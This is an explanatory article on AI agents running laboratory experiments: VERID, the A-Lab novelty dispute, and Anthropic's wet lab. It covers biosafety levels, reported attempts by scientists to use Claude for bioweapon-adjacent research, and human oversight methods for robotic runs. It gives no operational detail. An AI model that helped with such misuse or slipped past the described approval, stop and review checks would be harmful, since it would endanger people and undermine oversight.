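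Google has given its agents more of the experimental cycle to run. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that the company tested a closed loop in which the system designs molecules, arranges experiments on a liquid-handling robot, reads the results and revises its designs. The framework, VERID, continuously updates a software model of the workbench that records the robotic arm's position, the volume in each well, the reagents and the remaining pipette tips. Before sending a command, VERID checks that the tips won't hit anything or draw up air, and that the containers match. It checks the equipment and samples again before changing a plan.

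In one round of protein screening, Google's VERID system identified what appeared to be a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results. People still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot, and Google describes the system as a research prototype. VERID automates more of the experimental loop than GPT-5 did at Ginkgo, since it also arranges the robot's work, but people watch it more closely.

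### How often people have to fix things

At the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays, day and night. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes further experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the laboratory runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

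But it halts if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots can't always restart themselves. When they can't, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. This still happens after three years of operation, during which the developers have kept improving the laboratory.

To show how much human work remains, a laboratory would have to report how many stops occurred per hundred runs, how many of those the machines cleared themselves, and how long people spent on the rest. Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 a record of liquid-handling errors from round 4 onwards, but their paper doesn't report how often people had to step in.

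*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review of systems that work with materials such as gels, finds that these laboratories fail more often because of physical problems than because their software chose a slightly worse experiment than it could have. An agent may propose a mixture that clogs the dispenser or sets too early. Instruments drift and reagents age, so a setting that worked last month may fail today. A more intelligent model could anticipate some of these problems, but only if someone has recorded details such as the reagents' age.

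Agents can already do some of the troubleshooting when the problem is in the data. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) tested an agent on 203 measurements of thin films. A fixed program had analysed 183 of them and failed on 20. The agent resolved 16 of the failures by adjusting the program's settings within set limits, and declined to give a value for the other four because none would have been reliable. If a person had been checking every failure, the agent would have cut checks from about one measurement in ten to one in fifty.

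A physical fault is harder, because a failed repair can make it worse, as happened with Claude's foaming samples at Genentech. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent-run laboratory robot that stops and calls for a person if the same kind of fault occurs twice in a row on the same device, even if the system had classed the fault as one it could handle. It ignores the wording of the error message when it compares faults, because the volumes and times in the message differ each time. Under this rule, Genentech's scientists would probably have heard about the foam after the second bad reading.

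The agent can run that robot from anywhere, but a person has to certify the set-up in the room, at the robot's own computer. The system doesn't let people and the robot work on the deck at the same time.

Remote repair could reduce those visits. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) presents an interface that lets people fix disruptions by steering a robot from a distance. In one test, volunteers did an aiming task with or without a suggested path on the screen. Without the path, they focused more on the target and took more risks, which could be a problem near fragile glassware. People still do the repairs, so the laboratory would need fewer people on site without becoming much more autonomous.

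### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab became well known in 2023, the same year Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues published a paper on Coscientist, an early system that used language models to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. Coscientist helped show that a general-purpose model could direct laboratory work. The A-Lab's bolder claim led to a long dispute about how far to trust an autonomous laboratory's conclusions.

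*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei et al., 2023) presented the original results. The laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days, and the team reported that it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%. Machine learning helped to plan the experiments and identify the products.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected, and then wrote a fuller critique with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. Chemistry World (2024) reported that they had concluded the A-Lab discovered no new materials. The critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), appeared in a journal in March 2024.

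Their main objection concerned disorder. In many crystals, two kinds of atom share the same set of positions more or less at random. Crystals in which each kind has its own fixed positions are much easier to model, and the A-Lab's predictions were all of this type. According to Palgrave, two-thirds of them were just ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form, so the software had counted familiar materials as new.

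The critics also objected to how the A-Lab identified its products. X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on its structure, and chemists fit a calculated pattern to the measured one. Palgrave called the A-Lab's automated fitting "very beginner" and said it had misidentified some products. Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who was not part of the critique, noted that many of the patterns from supposedly different products were identical.

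Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. Ceder provided more data to show that the laboratory had made the compounds, and agreed that a person could do the fitting better. The aim, Ceder wrote, was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", without outside help from people. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of automation, but it does little to support the claim that the materials were new, which needed the best available analysis whether a person or a machine had made them.

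In *Author Correction*, later published in Nature, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They also removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake. After re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judged four inconclusive. If the four count as failures, the success rate drops from 71% to about 63%. The corrected title replaces "novel materials" with "inorganic materials".

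A machine can run experiments without help and still reach conclusions that an expert would reject. The A-Lab's critics were right about novelty, the claim that had made the paper famous. The team had a stronger case that the robots had made the intended compounds, because reviewers examined the new analysis and accepted most of the identifications.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, separate these problems by asking whether a laboratory carried out the experiment it intended, whether it used the result to choose the next one, and whether its records support its claims. The A-Lab did fairly well on the first two and badly on the third. Xu and colleagues also point out that a scripted platform with little freedom to adapt can produce very rigorous evidence if it measures its samples well.

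Later work on predicted materials has had the same problems. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a project that made seven of 16 target compounds, six of which had already been reported. It also warns that a compound missing from the main database of crystal structures may still be in the scientific literature. A language model could catch some of these cases by searching the literature, but someone has to make that search part of the work.

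GPT-5's project at Ginkgo was easier to check because its claim was narrower. The glow of a known protein shows fairly directly how much of it a mixture has made. GPT-5's explanations for why some ingredients helped are less certain. Smith and colleagues call them plausible but say they need further experiments. Google's false hit is encouraging because the control experiment exposed the mistake before the next round of designs.

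### Who did which task

In the table, "scripted machine" means equipment that carries out prepared instructions, whether a person or an AI model wrote them. "AI" includes machine learning of any kind. The A-Lab column describes the laboratory as it worked in 2026.

| Task | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | AutoLabs | Chemistry agent | Google's VERID | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People | Not disclosed | People |
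| Designing the experiment | AI, within limits set by people | People, with help from AI | People set limits; AI chose measurements | AI; people review | AI, with direction from people |
| Writing the protocol | People | AI | Not disclosed | AI; people check | Not disclosed |
| Doing the bench work | Scripted machine; people prepared and loaded materials | Scripted machine | Scripted machine for measurements; the rest not disclosed | Scripted machine | Robots; degree of scripting not disclosed |
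| Handling faults | People, with software checks on designs | AI checks instructions; physical repairs not disclosed | AI flagged failed samples; repairs not disclosed | AI system checks before runs; people supervise | People, when the robots can't reset themselves |
| Interpreting the results | AI | Not disclosed | AI; chemists confirmed | AI | AI; people verify |
| Deciding what comes next | AI chose mixtures; people changed the set-up | Not disclosed | AI, within limits set by people | AI | AI proposes; people set the direction |

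## Safety and human oversight

GPT-5's two flawed plates at Ginkgo wasted some reagents and machine time but apparently did no other harm. A model that directs laboratory machines could make much more serious mistakes, such as breaking equipment, injuring someone, or producing a wrong result that nobody notices. People could also deliberately use it to do harm. Anthropic has described safeguards against some of these dangers but has said very little about how people would oversee robots in its own lab.

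### Accidents and damaged equipment

A robotic arm can hit a microscope, drop a plate, or strike someone who reaches in to clear a jam. Laboratories with scripted automation already face these risks, but their scripts mostly repeat movements that people have tested. An agent can put together a sequence that nobody has tried.

The safety limits in MHS drivers should block many dangerous commands, but they are less useful when commands are dangerous only in combination. An arm could move at a permitted speed to a permitted position and still hit the head of a liquid handler that had moved there too. Someone has to prevent such collisions wherever machines share a space. According to Anthropic, Song used MHS at the University of Washington to link an arm and a liquid handler so that they could exchange plates without colliding. Two liquids that are safe to dispense separately may also react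 when mixed, which a volume limit won't prevent.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude learned about the physical world through text and images, and that limits in its physical reasoning "still require expert oversight". Retrying made the foaming samples at Genentech worse, and retrying with a jammed robot arm could break the arm.

### What the biosafety levels cover

An accident in a biology lab can also expose people to whatever is in the tubes. To limit this danger, laboratories match their precautions to the organisms they handle. Two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), publish the standard manual, whose 1984 edition formalised the present four levels, according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Biosafety Levels*. The precautions build up from one level to the next, as You On AI Field Guide's *Biosafety Levels* explains:

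| Level | What the laboratory handles | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Organisms that don't cause disease in healthy adults | Standard good practice, such as washing hands and disinfecting benches |
| BSL-2 | Organisms of moderate hazard | Protective clothing, and ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or release droplets |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that can cause serious disease when people inhale them | Controlled access and special ventilation |
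| BSL-4 | The most dangerous organisms, often with no treatment or vaccine | Airlocks and sealed suits with their own air supply |

Anthropic's lab works only at BSL-1 and BSL-2 and does "not handle pathogens that can infect humans", according to the company's September post, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Many BSL-2 organisms make people ill, but a lab can need BSL-2 precautions without deliberately working with any human pathogen. For example, laboratories routinely handle human cells at BSL-2 in case the cells carry an undetected virus.

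These are the most concrete safety limits Anthropic has given for the lab. They would still be useful if robots took over the bench work, because a spill of harmless bacteria mostly just needs cleaning up, whether a person or a robot causes it. However, Anthropic described the lab's current work and did not promise to keep the same limits later.

Biosafety levels also have little to do with who or what controls the equipment. A laboratory can meet every BSL-2 requirement and still have a badly programmed robot. Biosafety levels are also different from the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023. Anthropic modelled its levels on the biosafety levels, but they match safeguards to an AI model's capabilities rather than to the biological material being handled.

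### Wrong results that nobody notices

A safe experiment can still give the wrong answer, and some errors happen before any bench work starts. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* lists several that are easy to make with biological data. An agent might accidentally mix records from RefSeq and GenBank, two public collections of genetic sequences. It might also treat a partial genome as complete, or miss relevant records because databases label them inconsistently.

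Human biologists make these mistakes too, but an agent can repeat one across thousands of records in an afternoon and then design an experiment around the result. The robots may carry out that experiment flawlessly, with no instrument fault to reveal the mistake.

Testing more samples also produces more false results, even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose that a robotic laboratory tests 1,000 proteins, of which 10 really bind to a target. The test detects all 10 but also gives a false positive for 2% of the others:

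False positives: 990 × 0.02 ≈ 20

Share of positive results that are real: 10 / (10 + 20) ≈ 33%

Two-thirds of the 30 positives are false, although the test is right about 98% of the time. If the errors were random, repeating the test on all 30 would leave, on average, fewer than one false positive (20 × 0.02 = 0.4). If they came from evaporation at the edge of the plate, as much of the variation did in Tetsuwan's study, the same wells could give false positives again. Someone would have to recognize this possibility and run the repeats in different positions.

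Experimental controls are the usual way to catch false results, and one exposed the false hit in Google's closed-loop trial. Keeping the instruments' raw readings separate from the agent's account of them also helps, because a scientist who reads only the agent's summary may have no way to find an error the agent missed. Anthropic has not described how it would check the results of robotic experiments in its own lab.

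### Misuse and controls on access

On 10 September 2026, eight days before the Reuters story about the lab, Anthropic published a report on people who had used Claude for worrying biological research. In *Anthropic report*, a summary posted the same day, Céline Gounder (2026), a doctor who writes about public health, counts five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported developing biological weapons. Anthropic said it had blocked the scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

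The report didn't establish that any of the users wanted to make a weapon. One case involved research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic said it couldn't determine whether the researchers' intentions were malicious. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic closed the accounts because the work was sensitive and the users had tried to conceal it.

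Helpful and harmful biology often require the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of live vaccines, for which scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. In another example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic parts of a snake venom. A filter that blocked every request about dangerous organisms or toxins would also block a lot of medical work. A looser filter would carry more risk, since Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Fable 5 could give some malicious users "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

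Tom's Guide points out that an AI model can't do physical laboratory work, although it can speed up the work of someone with laboratory experience. That limit would offer less protection if a model could direct robots. A malicious user would still need a laboratory, materials and suitable machines, but might need less practical skill. The machine-written DNA assembly scripts that Liu and colleagues tested suggest that models can already provide some of that skill.

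Anthropic restricts what its public models will do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that the company blocked protein design and other sensitive biology tasks on Fable 5, its most capable model, when it published its protein-design results in August. In Claude Science, the company's research software, a different Claude model may handle some sensitive requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*.

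In September, Anthropic launched the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted biology researchers access to its most powerful models. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic вже керує лабораторією, що проводить біологічні експерименти*, says the launch came in the same week as the news of the lab. Vetting can give Anthropic information that a filter lacks, such as who is asking and where they work, which should let more legitimate scientists through. But the people in all five of Anthropic's cases were scientists, so checking credentials alone would not necessarily have kept them out. The company would also have to monitor what approved users did with their access.

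The programme controls access for outside researchers but doesn't determine what Claude may do in Anthropic's own lab, where the company can use unreleased models.

Anthropic is developing a "physical safety roadmap" for physical equipment, which it says is meant to strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse. It announced the roadmap in August without giving its contents or a date. It also plans to build more safety evaluations with the first users of MHS. It hasn't specified what these will measure, but they could test, for example, whether an agent obeys a stop command or recognises a dangerous combination of steps. Anthropic promises to publish findings from the preview as part of its safety guidance when it makes the standard open source.

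Open-sourcing MHS will make enforcement harder. Anthropic can close the account of someone who misuses Claude, but MHS works with any company's model, so that person could connect the same machines to another one. The drivers might still enforce their limits on speed and temperature, which protect equipment and people nearby, but they can't detect the purpose of an experiment.

### Approving, watching, stopping and reviewing

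An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that human oversight is essential but did not say what kind. Oversight that works well against one problem may be nearly useless against another.

| Form of oversight | What a person does | Where it helps most | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a protocol beforehand | Reads the plan and allows it to start | Wrong volumes, missing controls, experiments that nobody should run | Faults that appear only once the machines are moving |
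| Watching a run | Follows the machines in the room or through cameras | Spills, jams, misplaced plates | Errors that look normal, such as the wrong clear liquid in a well |
| Being able to stop a run | Halts the machines or withdraws permission | Keeping a known problem from getting worse | Problems that nobody has noticed |
| Reviewing results afterwards | Checks the data and the logs | Implausible readings and weak conclusions | Damage that has already happened |

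Of these checks, only approval beforehand can prevent a bad experiment from starting. It works best with a script, because with a live agent the scientist must approve either just a general plan or every command. In the dilution example, approving every command for 100 plates would take 2,800 approvals, and few people would read the last command as carefully as the first.

Approving a range of actions is more practical. For example, a scientist might let Claude change volumes between 50 and 150 microlitres but require permission for a new reagent. The academic chemistry agent similarly worked within limits it couldn't change. Such limits depend on people foreseeing what the agent might try. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) note that it is difficult to build biosecurity guardrails without knowing how some AI systems will behave.

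Having a person watch a run gives up much of the labour that automation saves. One person can watch several machines, but attention drifts during a routine run that lasts for hours. Software can do some of the watching and alert a person when a camera or sensor detects something odd, but people then see only the problems that the software recognises.

The ability to stop a run is useful only if someone has both the controls and the authority to use them. A night technician who sees an arm behaving strangely should be able to stop it without first finding the project leader. The stop should also work when the agent or the network has failed, which is a good reason to build it into the equipment. Stopping can still cause harm. A halted arm may be left holding an open plate, and a sample that needs cooling may warm up while staff decide what to do.

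Reviewing work afterwards takes the least time, but with robots, the damage it can prevent depends on how often it happens. If a laboratory runs ten plates a day and a scientist checks the results every Friday, the same mistake could affect all 50 plates from a five-day week. Checking after every tenth plate would limit the loss to ten, but would interrupt the scientist every day.

Anthropic has used some of these methods in its own experiments. In the robot-dog trial, a researcher approved Claude's commands, and in the protein-design study, people approved some of its requests. But the company has not publicly specified any of the four methods for future robotic work in its own biology lab. In the MHS announcement, it referred to "expert oversight" without specifying whether the expert would approve a plan, watch the run or check the results.

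Human scientists now do all the bench work, so they have many chances to notice a problem without a formal procedure. For example, a biologist handling a tube can see that it is foaming and put it down. If robots take over this work, the laboratory will lose those informal checks and need to design replacements.

### Outside review of a private laboratory

The *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* are the main US system for reviewing genetic engineering experiments. They cover work with DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made artificially. Whether an institution has to follow them depends on government funding. If it receives any NIH support for such research, it has to follow them in all its research of that kind, including projects that someone else funds.

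The institution must also have an institutional biosafety committee, which assesses the risks of experiments and must approve some of them before they start. The committee needs at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions under the Guidelines to publish their committees' meeting minutes.

A private company without NIH support for this research generally doesn't have to follow the NIH Guidelines unless a contract, another funder or a local law requires it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, applies them to private laboratories too. NIH encourages other companies to follow them voluntarily, and many do. Anthropic has not announced any NIH funding for its lab, so it probably doesn't have to follow them, though a joint project with an NIH-funded university could change that.

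Even with a biosafety committee, some of the work might get little scrutiny. The Guidelines exempt many routine experiments with harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*, the species in which Anthropic's scientists produced their vault proteins. Committees also focus on the organism, the added DNA and the containment. Some might ask who controls the liquid handler, but the Guidelines were not designed to test whether an AI model can operate one reliably.

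Other laws apply regardless of who funds the research. Anyone who wants to possess microbes or toxins on the federal "select agent" list generally has to register with the government and accept inspections. Anthropic's stated limits should keep the human pathogens on that list out of its lab. Employers also have to protect their staff from dangerous machinery, and this duty applies to a robot arm whether Claude directs it or it follows a script.

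No US rule in force in late 2026 appears to deal specifically with laboratory equipment directed by an AI model. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons and some dangers from using models inside the company. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a robot broke a microscope or ruined a month of data, the harm would fall far below that threshold. The EU's new machinery rules don't apply until January 2027, and they govern products sold in Europe, not how a Californian laboratory runs its experiments.

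Gounder finds gaps in AI safety rules, in the screening of DNA orders and in federal rules for risky research. Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, so Gounder goes too far in writing that no legal guardrails protect against potentially nefarious use. But that law doesn't specify which conversations an AI company must stop, which supports Gounder's stronger point that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily.

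Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed a biosafety committee or an external audit for its lab. Bot Mutiny found neither in the September post, and noted that what the public knows about the lab's oversight comes from the company's own short description. Their absence from the post is weak evidence that they don't exist, because a company wouldn't normally list its committees in a post about an enzyme. Bot Mutiny also found no report that the lab had caused harm or broken a rule.

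### The argument over the lab

Amodei has repeatedly named bioterrorism as one of the greatest dangers of AI, and he had called on the industry to slow down earlier in September, before news of the lab came out. That month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Сизов reports that Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and the founder of an AI coding startup, joked that the group known for predicting that everyone would die was now building a wet lab, and advised against it.

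Palihapitiya may have a commercial interest in criticising Anthropic, which also sells coding tools. But Anthropic is training Claude to be better at biology and, by one source's account, wants it to direct robots, even though it believes that a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab's low biosafety levels reduce the danger from an accident in the building, but the objection is about the harm the models and methods could do elsewhere.

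Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the company is "always balancing these things". Geo News' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, includes a fuller answer, that Anthropic wants to improve its models in ways that speed up the development of medicines while "being thoughtful and careful about how we deploy it to limit the risk". Kauderer-Abrams also said that the life sciences offer by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world. Amodei has a personal reason to care about this work, because a disease killed his father a few years before a cure arrived.

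The medical argument is good. Delay also harms patients, and leaving biology to less cautious companies wouldn't remove the danger. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 make its promise somewhat more credible, since blocking protein design makes the model less useful to paying scientists. But deployment limits mostly restrict customers. They protect less against mistakes or misuse inside the company, where staff can work with stronger models before anyone outside has access.

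*Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, critiques Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risks of another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1. The critique discusses the risks of using powerful models internally and criticises Anthropic for having developed no new automated tests for CB-2, one of its categories of chemical and biological risk, since at least 28 May 2026. The reviewers also question a test of biological design in which people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. They estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. If so, the test could have made Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it was.

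Other critics doubted the warnings in Anthropic's September bioweapons report, according to Reuters, and the journal *Science* covered the reaction. Their doubts are reasonable, because Anthropic could not establish what the chikungunya researchers intended, the public can't examine the full conversations, and an AI company may gain from publicity about how powerful its models are. But the report is more believable because Anthropic admitted its uncertainty instead of claiming to have caught a weapons programme, and waiting for proof of intent could mean acting too late.

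If Anthropic exaggerated what Claude could do for a weapons maker, giving Claude access to robots is less worrying, at least for now. If the company was right, the physical barrier that Tom's Guide described and the rules for letting a model cross it become more important. Anthropic could answer part of the criticism without revealing any research by saying who would approve and stop a robotic run, and whether anyone outside the company would check their decisions.
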